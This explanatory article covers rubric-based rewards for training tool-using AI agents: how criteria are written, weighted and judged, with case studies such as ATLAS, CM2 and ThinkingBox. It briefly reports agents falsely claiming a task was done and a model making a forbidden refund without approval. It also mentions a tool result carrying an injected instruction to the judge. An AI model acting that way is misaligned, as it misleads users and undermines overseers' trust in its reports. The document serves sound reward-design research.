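# Rubric Rewards for Training AI Agents on Tasks Without an Automatic Check

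## What a rubric reward is and when a task needs one

A rubric reward is a score used to train a language model, based on how well one attempt at a task meets a written list of criteria. Someone writes the list before training starts. For each attempt, a second language model (the judge) marks every item on the list, a formula combines the marks into one number, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The method is meant for tasks where no program can tell success from failure. Many of these tasks are done by AI agents, which are language models that act through outside programs such as booking systems, search engines and databases. Training an agent takes thousands of attempts, too many for people to mark by hand, so the marking has to be automatic.

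### One episode, from request to final answer

Microsoft's post *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a sandbox, an isolated copy of business tools and records in which agents can act without affecting real customers. In one case, a traveller with a hotel booking asks a support agent for a quiet room but leaves out the booking reference, so the agent has to ask for it. The traveller, played by another language model, gives the reference and adds that the room should be away from elevators and ice machines. The agent then makes a tool call, which names a program to run and supplies its parameters. In this call, the program is the one that fetches bookings and the parameter is the reference. The program returns the booking. A second call writes the preference into the booking's special-requests field, and a third marks the support ticket as solved. The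 agent then tells the traveller that the preference is subject to availability.

An episode, also called a trajectory or rollout, is everything from the first message to the last. Episodes vary between systems. In *Tool-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, the model takes up to ten steps. At each step it writes a short thought and Python code that calls tools, and the tools' output feeds into the next step.

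An episode can also fail even though its last message reports success. In the failure Microsoft describes, the agent collects the reference, checks the reservation and reports that it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty. The traveller finds out at check-in. A reward based only on the closing message could be as high for this episode as for the good one, and training would then reinforce the false report.

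### From scores to a changed model

Reinforcement finetuning further trains an existing model on its own scored attempts, whereas ordinary finetuning uses fixed correct answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that a grader scores every response the model produces, and the training algorithm shifts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Reinforcement finetuning therefore requires a grader but does not require anyone to supply a perfect episode.

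A widely used algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The current model attempts one task several times, which gives a group of *G* episodes. Each episode *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each episode, meaning how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

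Here *μ* is the mean of the group's rewards and *σ* is their standard deviation.

Suppose four episodes of the quiet-room task earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update raises the probability of what the model wrote in the first episode, lowers it for the last, and gives the middle two no push either way. Every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote in an episode gets that episode's advantage. Zhang and colleagues exclude text returned by tools from the update because the model did not write it. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go, and some versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

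Only score differences within the group matter, so a judge that adds 0.2 to every score changes nothing. A group in which all episodes score the same also contributes nothing, because every reward equals the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep only questions that the starting model answers correctly in two to eight of ten tries.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps. Two episodes with rewards of 0.70 and 0.72 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two episodes with rewards of 0 and 1. If the 0.02 gap is only noise in the judge's scoring, the model's update is just as large, but its direction is random. So a reward has to score better attempts at a task above worse ones, and the gaps between scores have to reflect real differences in quality.

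### Three sources of reward

The easiest reward to trust comes from an automatic verifier, a program that applies a fixed rule to decide whether the attempt succeeded. It may run test cases on a piece of code or compare a number with the known answer. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits such rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned scorer, which allows longer training. Automatic verifiers work only for tasks whose outcomes a program can check cleanly.

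Where there is no such program, a trainer can ask an LLM judge for one overall score. The judge may give a mark from 1 to 10, with or without a reference answer beside it. *Tool-R1* has a coarser version. A small judge model compares the agent's answer with a reference answer and returns one of three verdicts: correct (1), partially correct (0.5) or wrong (0). Zhang and colleagues call the judge's instructions a structured rubric, and the instructions do name accuracy, completeness, relevance and precision. But the judge returns no mark for any of them, only the verdict, so this is a single-score reward in substance. (The full reward adds up to 0.3 for code that parses and up to 0.3 for code that runs. An episode with a wrong answer and flawless code therefore still earns 0.6, against 1.6 for a correct one.)

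A task-level rubric splits the verdict up. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define it as a set of *k* criteria, each with a weight *w*ⱼ and a check *c*ⱼ that comes out as 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. In the simplest form the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

For an agent that searches for conference venues, compares them and recommends one, a rubric might give 3 points if every quoted price matches what a tool returned, 3 if the recommended venue holds the group, 2 for comparing at least three venues and 2 for stating what is still unconfirmed. An episode that fails only on the prices earns 7 out of 10, or 0.7. One that compares just two venues but meets the other criteria earns 0.8. A judge with only three grades would probably mark both partially correct and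 give them the same reward, so GRPO would not favor one over the other. The rubric gives them different rewards, but those are only as good as the weights and the judge's marks.

An automatic verifier fits the same formula because, as Gunjal and colleagues point out, it is a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks. One reward can include both program-checked criteria and other kinds, so using a rubric doesn't rule out automatic checks.

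### Where the method came from

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces rubrics to educational measurement. It says that evaluation of language models relied on overall judgements until about 2023, when evaluators began to split quality into named dimensions. Wolfe thinks no single paper deserves the credit for this change, because the instructions given to judges grew more detailed over time. By 2025, some benchmarks had a separate rubric for every item. The best known is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

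Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, then used rubrics for training instead of benchmarking. They had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on rewards based on those criteria. This produced better results on HealthBench than training on single-score rewards. However, the model only answered single prompts and did not call tools.

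Researchers have also used detailed criteria to grade and train agents. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks on 36 real tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models. It scores agents claim by claim. A month later, *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) used task-level rubrics as the training reward on about 300 tasks across 28 MCP servers.

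### Why many agent tasks lack a verifier

Some tasks lack a verifier only because the obvious one, which tests whether the agent made the right tool calls in order, is bad. A better test ignores the order and checks the records at the end, since there can be several valid ways to do the task. Microsoft gives an example of a tool-call test for the quiet-room request: fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, modify the booking, update the ticket. An agent could do everything the traveller wanted and still fail this test because it read the ticket first, skipped the unnecessary profile lookup, or repeated a read after a temporary error.

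That fix requires a correct end state that somebody can write down beforehand. The conference venue task doesn't have one, because several recommendations would be fine, prices may change from week to week, and the product is a page of prose. A single reference answer doesn't help much either. Wolfe describes the same problem with older text metrics, which score an output by its similarity to a reference, even though an answer to an open-ended task can differ from the reference and still be good.

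With agents, a plausible answer may rest on tool calls that failed. If the venue search returns an error and the agent fills in prices from memory, the final page can look just like one based on real search results. Failed calls are common enough for this to matter. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the research paper on ThinkingBox, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) sorted the failed attempts of 14 models by what was in the logs. On average, 80% of these attempts were labeled as an unsuccessful lookup, a tool error or an unmet precondition from which the agent did not recover. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. These labels describe what the logs contain and do not establish why the attempts failed. The grader therefore has to see the tool outputs as well as the answer.

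A task may still need a rubric even when a program can check the result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that a database query written to answer a question can return the expected result without meaning the same thing as the question. For example, a query for customers in France and a query for customers who pay in euros could return identical rows from a small test database.

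### Deciding whether a rubric is needed

The sensible order of work follows from all this, and it starts with the task and not with the judge.

1. List everything the task demands, including what the agent must leave alone.
2. For each demand, look for a trace that a program could read: a field in a record, a file, a number with a known value.
3. Write those checks, and try them on successful attempts that took different routes and on an attempt that did nothing. Li and colleagues' reviewers required their checks to reject inaction as well as wrong, missing and extra changes.
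4. Give what remains to a judge, in questions as narrow as the demand allows.

For the quiet room the list is short:

| Demand | Check |
|---|---|
| The preference is on the booking | Program compares the record |
| The ticket is solved, with the right resolution code | Program compares the record |
| No other record has changed | Program compares the whole database |
| The reply makes clear that the preference is subject to availability | Judge answers one yes/no question |

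A program can check every demand except the last, because the warning can be worded in many ways. That leaves a single yes/no question, which is hardly a rubric and needs no weights. In the conference venue task, a program can check the recommended venue's capacity if the agent has to name the venue in a fixed field, and perhaps some of the prices. It can't check whether the comparison is fair, whether the advice follows from it, or whether the agent admits what it could not confirm. A weighted list of criteria is worth writing when, as here, the parts a program can't check are most of what the user asked for.

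Mixed rewards are already in use. The model report *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes an agent-training reward whose main part combines rule-based checks with an LLM judge's assessment. Smaller terms cover output format and matching the user's language, and the developers tune the weights by domain and difficulty.

### A case where no rubric was needed

ThinkingBox shows how far the program's side of the list can reach. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal staff support, all of them office work of the sort that might seem to call for judgement. Li and colleagues graded 477 of the tasks on the final database and its changes alone. The other 30 add one or more yes/no questions about the reply, for instance whether the agent kept a confidential hotel classification to itself. The verdict is a product of the individual checks, each 0 or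 1, so one failure makes the whole verdict 0:

$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i$$

The same verdict then served as the training reward. Li and colleagues ran the starting model repeatedly on a larger pool of tasks and dropped those it nearly always passed or nearly always failed, which left 187 tasks, none of them from the benchmark. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on those tasks with GRPO, using groups of eight episodes and replacing any group whose rewards were all equal. After 50 training steps, the model succeeded in 60.78% of its benchmark attempts, up from 51.70%, with 20 attempts per task. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 5.65% to 13.33% with a lighter form of finetuning.

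*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), Microsoft's own post on the training, reports a larger change in consistency. The 27-billion-parameter model passed 38 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts before training and 107 after. One example is a request to switch a $1,450 hotel booking to a cheaper room, which company policy forbids without a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts before training, the model made the change anyway, refunded money and told the traveller that everything was done. After training, it changed neither the booking nor the payments in any of the 20 attempts. A judge reading only the closing messages might well have preferred the earlier behaviour, because it looks like good service.

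Training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve occasionally, without expanding the range of tasks it could solve. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean developer forum's account of the training release, the number of tasks the model solved at least once in 20 attempts fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Microsoft has not released the 187 training tasks. PyTorchKR also noted that Microsoft's blog described the benchmark as outside the training distribution, while the notes with the code described new tasks from the same workflow domains. The second description is safer to rely on. Li and colleagues did not train a comparison model on a rubric, so their result shows that database checks were enough for a large improvement, but not whether a rubric would have done worse.

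Li and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't check the agent's final message in the 477 tasks without a judge question. An agent could correct the booking, quote the traveller the wrong refund and still get the full reward. For support-desk tasks, one more yes/no question would mostly fix this. But a venue comparison or a research summary leaves no database record to check, so nearly all of the reward has to come from the criteria.

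## Writing the criteria for a task

Every task in the training set needs its own rubric, which can mean thousands of rubrics, so most projects have a strong language model write them. Depending on the project, the model is given only the user's request, a plan of how the work should go, or a complete recorded episode. With only the request, the model has to guess what the tools can return. A recorded episode removes the guesswork, but the model may then write criteria that require every later episode to repeat incidental details of the recorded one.

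### Criteria from the request: ATLAS

*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context*, from Microsoft Research, presents ATLAS, a system for training small models to use large collections of tools. GPT-5 writes each task's rubric before training, and the rubric stays fixed for all episodes of that task.

The instructions require GPT-5 to write exactly 12 criteria: five on task fulfilment, three on tool choice, two on grounding (whether the agent's claims match what its tools returned) and two on parameter accuracy. The criteria must not overlap, and each has a category, a description tailored to the task, and a weight from 1 to 10. A criterion gets a weight of 9 or 10 if the task fails without it, 7 or 8 if it has a large effect on success, 4 to 6 if it is useful but not essential, and 1 to 3 if it is a minor extra. Fulfilment criteria must get the highest weights, and tool choice criteria must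 generally get the next highest.

The researchers published one rubric in full. The request comes from someone preparing a livestream, who wants to know which game is dominating the charts on Steam, an online games store. The agent should then go to that game's subreddit (its forum on the site Reddit) and list the five hottest threads, with the title and number of comments for each. The user wants real numbers and names, backed by verifiable sources. In paraphrase, GPT-5 wrote these criteria:

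| No. | Category | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fulfilment | Picks a sensible Steam chart for "dominating", briefly justifies the choice, and gives the exact official title of the top game | 10 |
| 2 | Fulfilment | Makes fresh calls to both services, reports the retrieval time with its time zone, and acknowledges that the figures change quickly | 10 |
| 3 | Fulfilment | Finds the game's own subreddit despite variations in the name, and justifies the choice if there are several candidates | 9 |
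| 4 | Fulfilment | Gets exactly five different threads from the "hot" ranking, and explains whether pinned posts count | 9 |
| 5 | Fulfilment | Gives each thread's exact title and comment count, a link to each thread, and a link to the Steam source | 8 |
| 6 | Tool choice | Uses a dedicated, up-to-date source for Steam charts, with a fallback only if that source fails | 7 |
| 7 | Tool choice | Uses a Reddit tool that can sort by "hot" and stop at five, does not scrape web pages, and respects rate limits | 8 |
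| 8 | Tool choice | If the subreddit's name differs from the game's title, uses search tools to find it and checks its subscribers, description and activity | 8 |
| 9 | Grounding | Game, subreddit, titles and comment counts all match what the tools returned | 6 |
| 10 | Grounding | Uses the game name from the Steam tool in the Reddit search, and explains any mismatch | 7 |
| 11 | Parameters | Passes the right subreddit, the "hot" sorting and a limit of five, and reads the comment count, not the vote score | 5 |
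| 12 | Parameters | Sets the Steam tool to return the current chart leader, and documents which chart that is | 6 |

### Problems with the Steam rubric

Much of this is sensible, including the point about pinned posts, which a person writing quickly might leave out. But several criteria combine many demands. Criterion 2, on current data, contains at least four: fresh calls, a retrieval time, a time zone and a warning that the figures may change. Criterion 5, on thread details, combines titles, comment counts and two kinds of link. If an agent gets everything in criterion 5 right except the links, the rubric doesn't specify what score it should get. Judges also make more mistakes on criteria that combine demands.

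The rubric demands timestamps, time zones and a written defence of the chosen chart, none of which the user mentioned. (The demand for links is easier to defend, because the user wanted verifiable sources.) The weights make this worse. Suppose one agent finds the right game, threads and counts but gives no retrieval time, so the judge awards half marks for current data. Another agent gives the time but gets every comment count wrong, and the judge awards half marks for thread details. The five fulfilment weights add up to 46, so the first agent loses 5/46, or 0.11, of its fulfilment score, and the second loses 4/46, or 0.09. The fulfilment criteria are meant to measure whether the user got what they asked for, yet they rank the answer with the wrong counts higher, though the grounding criteria would probably reverse that order in the total.

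The criteria also overlap, although the prompt forbids it. The choice of Steam chart comes up under fulfilment (1), tool choice (6) and parameters (12), and finding the right subreddit affects four criteria (3, 8, 10 and 11). The tool-choice criterion about searching for the subreddit (8) applies only if the names differ. If they match, the agent has nothing to search for, and the judge has to decide without guidance from the rubric whether that deserves full marks or none.

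The fixed quota probably contributes to all this. A competent agent could finish the task in two or three tool calls, but GPT-5 still had to write five criteria about tool choice and parameters. The quota makes the rubrics uniform, which is convenient for the scoring code, but it pads the rubrics for short tasks and may leave long tasks with too few fulfilment criteria.

### Should the writer see a sample solution?

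The ATLAS paper gives two different descriptions of the prompt GPT-5 received for writing the criteria. According to the main text, the prompt includes only the task and the available tools, and leaves out episodes because long and noisy ones could bias the criteria. The prompt in the appendix has slots for the request and a sample solution, but none for a list of tools. Its instructions are to leave room for other valid approaches and not to rely solely on the sample solution. Anyone reproducing ATLAS has to choose between these two methods.

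A model that writes criteria without seeing the solution may have to guess what the tools can do. It will then write criteria that require things the tools can't deliver, or it will hedge. The Steam rubric has a good deal of hedging. For example, the criterion on Steam parameters suggests a global region and a PC platform "as appropriate", which reads like a guess at settings the tool may not have.

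A sample solution shows the rubric writer what is possible, but it makes one approach look like the correct one. If the sample used the best-seller chart, the rubric may penalise an agent that used the most-played chart, though both are reasonable measures of "dominating". An error in the sample can also become a requirement in the rubric. It seems better to give the writer the tool descriptions and, if it sees any solutions, two or three that take different approaches.

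Writing criteria from the request alone can also be more methodical than it was here. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a baseline in which a model first identifies the constraints the user stated explicitly, then sketches what a strong answer has to cover and how answers are most likely to fail. It then writes four to seven questions, each of which can be checked independently. The baseline judges single replies without tools, but the same sequence would suit agent tasks. Starting from explicit constraints gives the writer less reason to add timestamps.

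### Criteria from a plan and a teacher's attempts: SynthAgent

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, avoid part of the guessing by inventing the task and its rubric together. Their system, SynthAgent, works in this order:

1. A large model, Qwen3-235B, takes a short description of an imaginary person, such as an engineer debugging a database, and writes the workflow that this person would follow: check the logs, verify the state of the database, roll back the last release.
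2. It invents the tools for the job and adds a forbidden action, such as rebooting the system.
3. It rewrites the request so vaguely that an agent has to ask for the missing details, which only a simulated user knows.
4. The same large model, acting as teacher, attempts the task four times.
5. A language model compares these episodes with the workflow and extracts the subgoals and the necessary questions to the user.

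Lyu and colleagues discard the task if the teacher left too much of the workflow undone. Otherwise, the rubric consists of the subgoals, the required questions and the forbidden action. The subgoals have no individual weights, but taking the forbidden action reduces the reward to zero.

One example task is to create a weekly newsletter for an elderly person. Its rubric has seven subgoals, including transcribing a voice message, finding a suitable quotation and formatting the email. It also lists five things the agent must ask about or confirm, and has one prohibition, which is that the agent must not transcribe a recording if it is longer than 90 seconds or the agent has not confirmed its length.

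The advantage over ATLAS is that the subgoals come from work a model has carried out, at least with simulated tools. The weakness is that the teacher's habits can become requirements. In the newsletter rubric, generating an audio narration is a subgoal, but the agent is also required to ask whether the user wants narration. If the user says no, an agent that correctly leaves it out misses the subgoal. Several subgoals also name a particular tool, so an agent that writes a good description of the photo without the named tool may get no credit, even though Lyu and colleagues intend the subgoals to be reachable in several ways.

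The number of teacher attempts doesn't seem to matter much. Lyu and colleagues built rubrics for 5,000 tasks from two, three or four attempts, and the models trained with them performed about equally well. They think this is because the workflow supplies most of the rubric. That is plausible, but they didn't test a rubric built from the workflow alone, so the experiment doesn't show what the first two attempts contribute.

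### Criteria from a recorded episode: CM2

Zhang, Song and colleagues (*CM2*, 2026) start from a finished conversation. They took 310,000 synthetic conversations between users and tool-using agents from a public NVIDIA dataset and filtered them down to 30,000. GPT-5 did most of the filtering, running up to six checks on each conversation and rejecting it at the first sign of a fault. A strict filter makes sense because an error in a conversation could otherwise become part of the standard. They kept 8,000 of the more complex conversations for reinforcement learning.

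GPT-5 then reads each conversation and writes a separate checklist for every turn, meaning one user message and everything the agent does until it replies. Each item contains:

- a yes/no question;
- a pointer to the passage in the recording that it comes from;
- the kind of step to look at, such as a tool call or the final reply;
- an explicit condition for passing, and examples of failure;
- any other items that must pass first;
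- a mark showing whether the conversation can continue if the item fails;
- a weight, with the weights for a turn adding up to 1.

In one published rubric item, the payments on a van exceed the user's $500 target. To pass, the agent's reply must offer at least one way to lower the cost and must not include a caption. The item has a weight of 0.2 and depends on an earlier item. A judge can apply this criterion much more easily than "handles the budget well". However, it still combines two conditions, which shows how hard it is to get a model to write single-demand criteria even when the instructions require them.

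The checklists cost about $0.10 per conversation, or roughly $800 for all 8,000. That was a negligible part of the expense, since the training run used 64 GPUs for 680 hours.

Two of the rules given to GPT-5 are meant to keep the checklist from requiring an agent to copy the recording. An agent may take different steps if it reaches the same verifiable result and respects the user's requirements, and the checklist must leave out the recording's failed attempts and corrections. Leaving these out means the agent doesn't have to repeat someone else's mistakes, but the checklist then gives no credit for recovering from an error, which agents need to learn to do.

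A recording also contains facts that may change. If GPT-5 wrote a checklist from an episode of the Steam task, the obvious item would check whether the agent named a particular game, and a correct answer might fail that item a week later. CM2 partly avoids this problem because its tools are simulated, and an agent that repeats a recorded call gets the recorded output. With live tools, the item would have to compare the agent's answer with what the tool returned in the current episode.

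### Tests for a criterion

The three systems' instructions have enough in common to yield some tests that a writer can apply to any criterion before training.

The judge must be able to settle a criterion from the episode. The rule about respecting Reddit's rate limits is a poor criterion because an episode usually contains no evidence about them unless the agent breaks one and gets an error. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish constitutive criteria from presupposing ones. A constitutive criterion contains the knowledge needed to grade it, for example "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". A presupposing criterion, such as "gives an accurate explanation of why water expands", leaves the judge to supply the answer. The researchers compared four judge models with a reference judge, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance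 and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Average kappa was 0.72 on constitutive criteria and 0.61 on presupposing ones. All four judges showed this gap, but its size is uncertain because only 59 judgements were on presupposing criteria, against 5,327 on constitutive ones. In the Steam rubric, "picks a sensible chart" is presupposing, while "the named game is first in a chart that a tool returned" is constitutive.

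A criterion should not overlap with the others. The writer can check for overlap by imagining one mistake and counting the criteria it would fail. For example, an agent that reports votes instead of comments would lose marks for thread details, grounding and Reddit parameters (5, 9 and 11), so that one mistake carries a much larger penalty than anyone intended.

A criterion affects a GRPO update only if some episodes pass it and others fail. *DRACO* (2026), which adds criteria during training, therefore has its criterion writer look for real shortfalls in an episode and drop anything the agent clearly did well. I would not follow this advice completely. A criterion against inventing prices is worth keeping even if every early episode passes it, because the agent may start inventing them later. *DRACO*'s instruction to look harder for subtle flaws in a successful episode is also likely to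 produce demands that no user made.

Finally, a criterion should allow for other valid approaches, usually by describing the result without naming the tool that produced it. A criterion about method is justified if the method matters, as when the user has forbidden something or a correct figure might be a lucky guess. Even then, it may not apply at every stage. *ClawTrack* (2026), a benchmark that grades agents step by step, varies its criteria by stage so that an agent still exploring doesn't lose marks for not yet having verified its results.

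A rubric can still be bad even if all its criteria pass these tests, because it may omit something important. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) measures whole rubrics by two rates: the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail. For the Steam task, a writer could test the rubric on a few good answers that use different charts and a few bad ones with invented counts or the wrong subreddit. If an output has to meet every criterion to pass, the demand for timestamps will fail most of the good answers. For a weighted reward, the equivalent check is whether every good answer scores higher than every bad one.

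### How small should a criterion be?

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) recommends splitting criteria that bundle several demands, but only until each criterion is the smallest unit that still means something. It calls this rule "maximum viable atomicity" and warns against always splitting until each criterion contains a single demand. The researchers work at Surge AI, a company that supplies expert-written training data.

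Splitting one requirement into several criteria can give partial credit to a useless answer. In the Steam task, suppose the writer splits "names the top game" into four criteria: the reply names a game, the game is on Steam, the title is spelled correctly, and the game is currently first. An agent that names the wrong Steam game can still meet the first three, and it may earn more credit for its later work on the wrong subreddit. The writer should drop those three criteria. The same reasoning suggests putting a thread's title and comment count in one criterion, because the user needs both together.

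On that basis, a shorter rubric for the task might be:

1. The named game is first in a Steam chart that the agent retrieved in this episode.
2. The threads come from that game's own subreddit.
3. They are the top five in the "hot" ranking that the tool returned, with or without pinned posts.
4. Each thread appears with the title and comment count that the tool returned.
5. The reply identifies the sources of its data.

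A program could check most of this list against the logged tool outputs, which wasn't apparent from the original 12 criteria. Some overlap remains, because an agent that gets the game wrong will also get the subreddit wrong. One way to handle this is to use dependencies like CM2's, so that the subreddit item counts only if the game is right.

Mehta and colleagues give two more rules, which are more about how the writer works than how the criteria are worded. The first is to write for the user's intent. Their example is a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward lists of beginner's vocabulary. Their experts therefore read several model responses and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria.

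The second is to test each criterion on the judge that will apply it. The expert grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge agrees. Then the expert edits the response so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked "his heart" as a violation. Changing the criterion to specify repeated initial *stressed* consonant sounds solved the problem. This procedure is slow, but it catches faults that a writer would probably miss when rereading the rubric.

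### When the task is the problem

Some requests are too open for careful wording of the criteria to help. For example, a request to explain machine learning has so many good answers that the criteria will be either vague or arbitrary. Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that in such cases the writer should change the request along with the rubric, and QUBRIC is their method for doing so.

One method first collects answers from four strong models and extracts key points, the pieces of knowledge that a full answer should contain. A language model picks one or two of these and builds a realistic scenario whose only correct answer centers on them. Another model call checks that the scenario is consistent and doesn't give the answer away. To write the criteria, the system compares a strong model's response with one from the model about to be trained, and focuses on what the weaker response lacks.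 It then keeps only tasks that the model about to be trained passes between 20% and 50% of the time.

The key points matter because asking for a narrower question without them can produce criteria that every response fails. One original request was about safe testosterone levels in men. A rewrite without key points asked for the upper limit in a specific 2018 guideline. All four sampled responses failed all six of the resulting criteria, so the criteria did not separate good responses from bad. The rewrite with key points described a powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL and asked for an assessment. On 10 of its 13 criteria, some responses passed and others failed.

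The training results are consistent with this account. On the hard prompts in the ArenaHard benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model scored 71.0. Rubric training on the original requests lowered the score to 68.6, while QUBRIC raised it to 76.5. Using scenarios without key points gave 73.6, and writing criteria without looking at the weaker response gave 71.1. However, the model got slightly worse at following strict format instructions. The tasks all called for written answers without tools, so it is unclear how much the results would carry over to agents.

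SynthAgent suggests that the idea can be adapted to vague requests. It makes its requests vaguer, whereas QUBRIC makes them narrower, but in both the task and the rubric come from the same source, and the rubric writer knows what the request was meant to achieve. This matters for agents, which have to handle vague requests from users. A trainer could leave "dominating the charts" in the request and tell the rubric writer that any current Steam chart is acceptable, which would remove most of the hedging from the Steam rubric.

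### Model-written and expert-written rubrics

The strongest evidence for expert writers comes from *RubricBench* (2026), which kept the judge and its settings fixed and changed only the rubric. The judge picked the better of two responses, using either its own criteria or criteria written by people. Its choices matched human preferences clearly more often with the human criteria, and giving the models more computation at test time did not close the gap. Mehta and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in the conclusion but did not make the measurement, put the difference at roughly 27 points of accuracy.

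*RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training agents to act safely, found by contrast that model-written rubrics and a human-revised version gave broadly similar scores on 200 training tasks. GPT-5.1's rubrics came closest to the human version, with a weighted average error of 0.115, about the same as the 0.120 variation between five of GPT-5.1's own attempts. The human version was generally stricter, which suggests that models tend to write criteria that are too lenient or leave something unspecified.

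These results can both be right. RubricBench tests whether a model can work out what matters in an unfamiliar request, while RUBAS has fixed dimensions to fill in. A human-revised rubric may also stay closer to a model's draft than one an expert writes from scratch. The most useful experiment to run would train two agents on the same tasks, one with expert rubrics and one with model-written ones. Neither comparison did this, and the ATLAS, SynthAgent and CM2 papers don't include it either.

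For now, the number of tasks is a reasonable guide to how much human review is practical. ATLAS trained on 304 tasks, few enough for experts to revise every rubric. SynthAgent has 15,096, which is too many for that. For ClawTrack, experts wrote 40 rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 turned the principles behind them into reusable instructions for writing more. After automatic consistency checks, human annotators revised or rejected the resulting rubrics. For a set as large as SynthAgent's, people could review only a sample. It should include tasks where every episode fails the same criterion, because the rubric may be at fault.

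## Scoring an episode against the criteria

To score an episode, the judge reads the user's request, the criteria and a text record of the episode. It returns a mark for each criterion, sometimes with reasons. It doesn't need the weights, because code applies them afterwards.

### What the judge has to see

As in the quiet-room case, the record must include the tool calls and their results as well as the final reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct episodes from a simulated customer-support desk and planted one mistake in each. Four of the six kinds of mistake, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. A judge given only the request and the reply cannot tell these episodes from the correct ones, however capable it is.

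The record also has to separate what the agent did from what it only wrote about doing. A tool call written inside the agent's private reasoning never reaches a tool, and in CM2, Zhang and colleagues tell the judge that such a call is not valid.

Tool results need some caution too, because strangers write much of their content. For example, a Reddit thread title could include an instruction to mark every criterion as met. The judge prompt in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) labels the whole record as untrusted evidence and tells the judge to treat any instructions in tool results only as facts about what the agent saw. Any judge that reads live web content needs a similar rule.

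Sometimes the record lacks the fact needed to score a criterion. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that the judge then relies on its prior beliefs and may penalise valid approaches it doesn't know. In the Steam task, the top game may have come out after the judge's training data ended, so the judge might think a correct title was made up. The prompt should therefore tell the judge to rely on the record, not its memory.

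### Long tool outputs

A single tool call can return more text than a model can read. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* caps each tool response in ATLAS at 4,000 (the paper gives no unit). Suppose the agent reports the comment count of the fifth Reddit thread, but the recorded response stops after the third. The judge's conclusion should depend on whether the response was cut before the agent read it or only in the record.

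- If only the judge's copy is short, the agent may have read the number and reported it correctly, but the judge cannot confirm it.
- If the agent's copy was short too, the agent cannot have read the number there. The claim is unsupported even if it happens to be right.

ATLAS seems to be the second case, since the truncation is part of the code that runs the episodes. But a judge can't tell this from the text, so the record needs a note at each cut on whether the agent saw the missing part.

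Summaries have a similar problem. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark from which ATLAS took its 28 tool servers, uses a language model to compress each tool output before it enters the record. A summary usually keeps more of the relevant content than truncation does, but the judge then compares the agent's claims with another model's paraphrase. If the summary drops or changes a number, the mistake may look like the agent's. In one ATLAS variant, the agent writes programs that call the tools. Intermediate results stay in program variables, which saves context for the agent but keeps much of the evidence out of the transcript.

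The best remedy is probably to store every raw output outside the agent's context and let the judge retrieve what it needs. *OpenComputer* (2026) evaluates agents that operate desktop software. Its judge first reads the agent's reasoning and actions to find the few steps likely to hold evidence for each criterion. It then scores the criterion from the screenshots of those steps, and can retrieve more if they are not enough.

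The judge also needs a way to answer that it cannot tell. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* has a separate response for insufficient evidence. Without one, the judge has to guess or fail every claim it can't confirm. Failing unconfirmed claims would be unfair to agents whose tools return long outputs. An agent that requested fifty threads and reported the top five could score lower than one that requested only five, even though both gave the user the same answer.

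### Task fulfilment: list the requirements, then mark them

For task fulfilment, the judge lists everything the user asked for, looks for evidence that the agent delivered each item, and counts the items delivered. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Yi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) adapts the MCP-Bench judge prompt to require this order. A task-level rubric already lists most of the items, but the judge still has to split any criterion that combines several demands.

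An episode printed in the ATLAS paper shows why the list helps. A user wants a "breakout radar" for three cryptocurrencies and asks five questions about each:

1. How does the current price compare with its average over the past day?
2. What is the difference in percent?
3. Is the price rising or falling over 15 minutes?
4. Has trading volume jumped or dropped over five minutes?
5. Is this a breakout?

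The agent's answer covers only Bitcoin and leaves out the breakout verdict, although its tidy block of data looks complete. It addresses four of the 15 items on the list, and no one has yet checked whether what it says about those four is true.

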